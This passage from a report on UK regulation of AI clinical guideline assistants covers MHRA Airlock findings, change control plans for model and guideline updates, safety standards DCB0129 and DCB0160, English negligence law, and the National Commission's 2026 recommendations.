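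Another of TORTUS's safeguards was meant to block instructions that conflicted with its purpose. It worked well in artificial tests full of such instructions but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the system. The Warsaw chatbot's results suggested that test questions written by a model can mislead in a similar way.

Accidental drift doesn't automatically move a product into a higher class. The case study report treats hallucinations and omissions as safety risks for the manufacturer to control, whereas a feature designed to guide clinical decisions may change the product's intended purpose. Small features can also add up. Numan, a digital healthcare company, brought a wellness coach to the Airlock that it planned to extend with explanations of blood test results. Participants thought each feature might be low-risk alone, but that clinical data,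 a long memory and personal advice together made the coach look like a medical device. A guideline assistant could also come to look like one if successive updates added a memory of past questions, a box for pasting letters and a button for drafting plans, even if no single update seemed important.

Workshop participants also worried that strict limits would lead users to switch to a general-purpose model that answers anything. If a grounded assistant refuses a doctor's question, the doctor may ask ChatGPT instead, which is more likely to give American advice.

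### How doctors' checking may fade

Developers often rely on the clinician to catch errors, but the MHRA's second-phase report warns against treating this as a fixed safeguard, because people tend to check less as they come to trust a product. TORTUS had a precision of 0.989 in real use, so only about 1% of its output counted as wrong or unsupported. A doctor who has found no errors in the last fifty notes will probably read the next one quickly.

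Workshop participants expected this decline, which is plausible, but the Airlock didn't measure it. They suggested tracking how long users spend on a review and how much they edit. Doctors don't usually edit answers to guideline questions, so a developer could instead record how often doctors open the cited recommendation. A steady fall would be an ambiguous warning, because doctors who know the guideline well have less reason to open it.

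Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves. The discussion led to a proposal to combine the frequency of errors with their severity. A guideline assistant's errors should also be weighted by severity, so that a wrong dose counts for more than a wrong paragraph number.

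### Agreeing updates in advance

A manufacturer may need a fresh assessment when it makes a "significant" change to an approved device, but the rules are quite unclear about what counts as significant for AI. Panakeia, which makes software for bowel cancer slides, improved its product's performance without changing its purpose or risk class, and found that current guidance didn't make clear how to treat the update. Significance also doesn't depend only on the kind of technical change. DeepX AI, which assesses skin lesions, showed that removing a step in which a clinician confirms the result could raise the risk even if the model stayed the same.

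A predetermined change control plan is meant to let a manufacturer update an assistant without a full reassessment each time. The plan sets out the updates the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would stop the release. An Approved Body has to agree to the plan first, and only updates within the plan avoid a full reassessment.

Latham & Watkins' *MHRA publishes draft amendment to the UK medical devices regulations* describes provisions for such plans in new draft rules. The MHRA published the draft on 8 May 2026, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*. The provisions cover only devices that an Approved Body oversees, which excludes Class I products, so they wouldn't apply to most simple guideline assistants. Developers of those assistants can already change the model or the corpus without asking an Approved Body.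 They could still adopt a plan voluntarily, and a hospital could require one by contract.

NHS England drew up a plan of this kind for Safe Summarisation, its language model tool for hospital discharge summaries. The plan had no legal force, because UK law did not yet provide for one. It covered four categories of change:

- the prompt
- referential data, the reference material the tool uses
- the foundation model, the large language model underneath
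- the monitoring settings.

Each category of change has its own triggers, required evidence, red-amber-green status and human sign-off. The plan blocks an update if it misses the threshold on any of the measures that NHS England would monitor in daily use. These include the hallucination rate, completeness and groundedness, which is similar to faithfulness. Replacing the model can be a major or minor change, depending on whether the new model belongs to the same family and reasons in the same way as the old one.

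In its account, the MHRA concentrates on how these thresholds work rather than on their values, but it insists that they make clinical sense. Suppose an update lowers completeness from 98.0% to 97.5% on 2,000 test questions, which means ten more incomplete answers. The update is probably fine if those ten answers lack a web link, but not if they all lack a warning about pregnancy. The average is the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the incomplete answers. Safe Summarisation's work also confirmed that marking by a language model is not enough on its own.

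### Three updates to a guideline assistant

No Airlock report applies NHS England's categories to a guideline assistant. The table illustrates how a developer might apply them, treating the guideline corpus as referential data.

| Update | Category | Checks before release | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE corrects a typing error | Referential data | Software compares the old and new text. A clinician reviews any change to a number, unit, drug name or "not" | Link to NICE's page until the developer fixes the problem |
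| NICE recommends a new first-line drug | Referential data | Questions on patients who should get the drug and patients who shouldn't, plus a pharmacist's sign-off | Stop answering on that topic and link to NICE's page |
| The developer changes the model | Foundation model | The full question set, including refusals, "offer" and "consider", and drift into advice on individual patients | Keep the old model |

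Correcting a typing error can change a dose tenfold, for example from "5 mg" to "50 mg". The plan should therefore sort corrections by what they change, not by how NICE labels them.

The new first-line drug is the most awkward of the three cases. NICE's February 2026 change to diabetes treatment didn't alter an assistant's purpose, but it changed the correct answer for many patients. If a developer had to wait months for approval, it would break the daily-refresh rule in NICE's API licence, and its assistant would keep giving superseded advice. The practical solution is to agree in advance that the developer may replace NICE's text with NICE's newer versions, subject to the tests. Adding a new subject, such as cancer in children, would need separate agreement.

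Software companies usually deal with a bad update by restoring the previous version. That works for a model, but restoring an old guideline would bring back the old advice, so a developer needs a way to withhold the assistant's answers on one topic while the rest of the product keeps running.

A new model can change every answer at once, including answers about guidelines that haven't changed for years. Before switching, the developer can run the new model alongside the old one, without showing users its answers, and compare how the two respond to real questions. The developer should avoid changing the model and a major guideline on the same day, or it won't know which caused a new error. Some AI companies change a model without changing its name, and Airlock participants reported that such shifts are hard to record as separate updates. A developer should use a fixed version of the model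 where the supplier offers one, and rerun the tests regularly where it doesn't.

### Who answers for an outdated recommendation

Suppose an assistant in an English hospital was still using January's diabetes guideline in March 2026, and a doctor followed its advice to start a newly diagnosed patient on standard-release metformin alone.

NICE is responsible for what its guideline says, but it had already published the right advice and disclaims liability for how others use its content. The developer had the duty to replace the text. In the English NHS, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. The developer must identify what could go wrong, keep a log of the hazards and controls, and write a safety case. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees this work. An out-of-date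 corpus is an obvious hazard, so omitting it from the log would reflect badly on the company.

The hospital has a matching duty under DCB0160, which covers putting health software into use. It needs its own safety officer and assessment, because risks depend on local arrangements that the developer can't see. Here the hospital should have asked how quickly updates arrive, told staff how to check the version and named someone to receive alerts. It would also need to review the assessment after a major update.

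The doctor remains responsible for the prescription, but how much she could reasonably have noticed depends partly on the assistant's design. She had a warning if the screen showed "last checked in January", but little reason for suspicion if it showed only "NICE guideline NG28".

Both standards require a process for managing risk. Neither sets a minimum accuracy or specifies who pays if a patient is harmed. If the assistant is a medical device, regulations made in 2024 also require its manufacturer to monitor it after release. Device law doesn't require this for other products. The MHRA accepts that this leaves a gap and recommends that developers, hospitals and professional bodies find proportionate ways to oversee those products.

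### How English courts treat guidelines

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence must show that the care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have accepted what she did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

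A guideline is evidence of what responsible doctors do, but it doesn't decide a negligence case. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), the High Court refused to treat a departure from NICE guidance as negligent on its face, though this may call for an explanation. Following a guideline usually helps a doctor's defence, but it helps less if the recommendation plainly didn't suit the patient, for example because she had a condition the guideline excludes.

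Relying on an assistant differs from following NICE. In the metformin example, the doctor followed a superseded recommendation that the software presented as current. Under *Bolam*, a court would probably ask whether responsible doctors would have trusted the answer without opening the source. That may depend on how widely doctors use such tools, what the hospital told them and how unusual the advice looked. As assistants improve, a doctor might also have to explain why she ignored one.

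No well-known English judgment concerns a clinician who relied on a language model's advice, though settlements and minor rulings are easy to miss. The American lawsuits against OpenAI concern advice to patients, and their allegations are not rulings. As the law firm Browne Jacobson notes, it is settled that an AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient must sue a person or an organisation. An NHS hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and could then try to recover money from the developer under the contract between them. A patient might also claim directly against the developer for a defective product, but it is unclear how far the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied on its own.

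The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, has been preparing a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Such statements can guide lawyers but don't bind the courts.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Its remit included how to distribute liability, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). The Commission (2026) gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people before publishing its report on 10 September.

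The independent commission's best-known proposal would treat new AI models like learner drivers, starting them under close supervision in selected places and authorising them more fully if they perform well there. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) also lists continuous monitoring in real use, public information on the safety of particular devices and stronger enforcement powers. HTN's fuller account includes fines for manufacturers and ways to authorise changes in advance. The commission also wants to define medical devices more clearly and address the weaknesses of self-declared Class I products, some of which may need more oversight before use. These last two proposals matter most to guideline assistants because they could extend independent checks to products that now escape them.

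The commission recommends shared responsibility. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state which risks each will control, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after a product arrives. The health department would develop tools to help hospitals judge whether they are ready for AI. It would also bring organisations together to ensure that patients have redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. These proposals are sensible, but as reported they don't specify how damages should be divided between a doctor's employer and a developer. A small hospital negotiating with a large software company may also get a contract that favours the company.

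The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 and set out first steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance doesn't itself change the law, and several proposals would need new regulations or guidance. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for the Airlock's third phase, which will focus on monitoring and managing devices after release, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

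Neither the MHRA's summary of the recommendations nor HTN's account mentions how soon an assistant must adopt a new clinical guideline. The MHRA could measure how long adoption takes as part of continuous monitoring, at least for products that count as devices. For a simple look-up tool, NICE's licence or the hospital's contract would still have to set the deadline.
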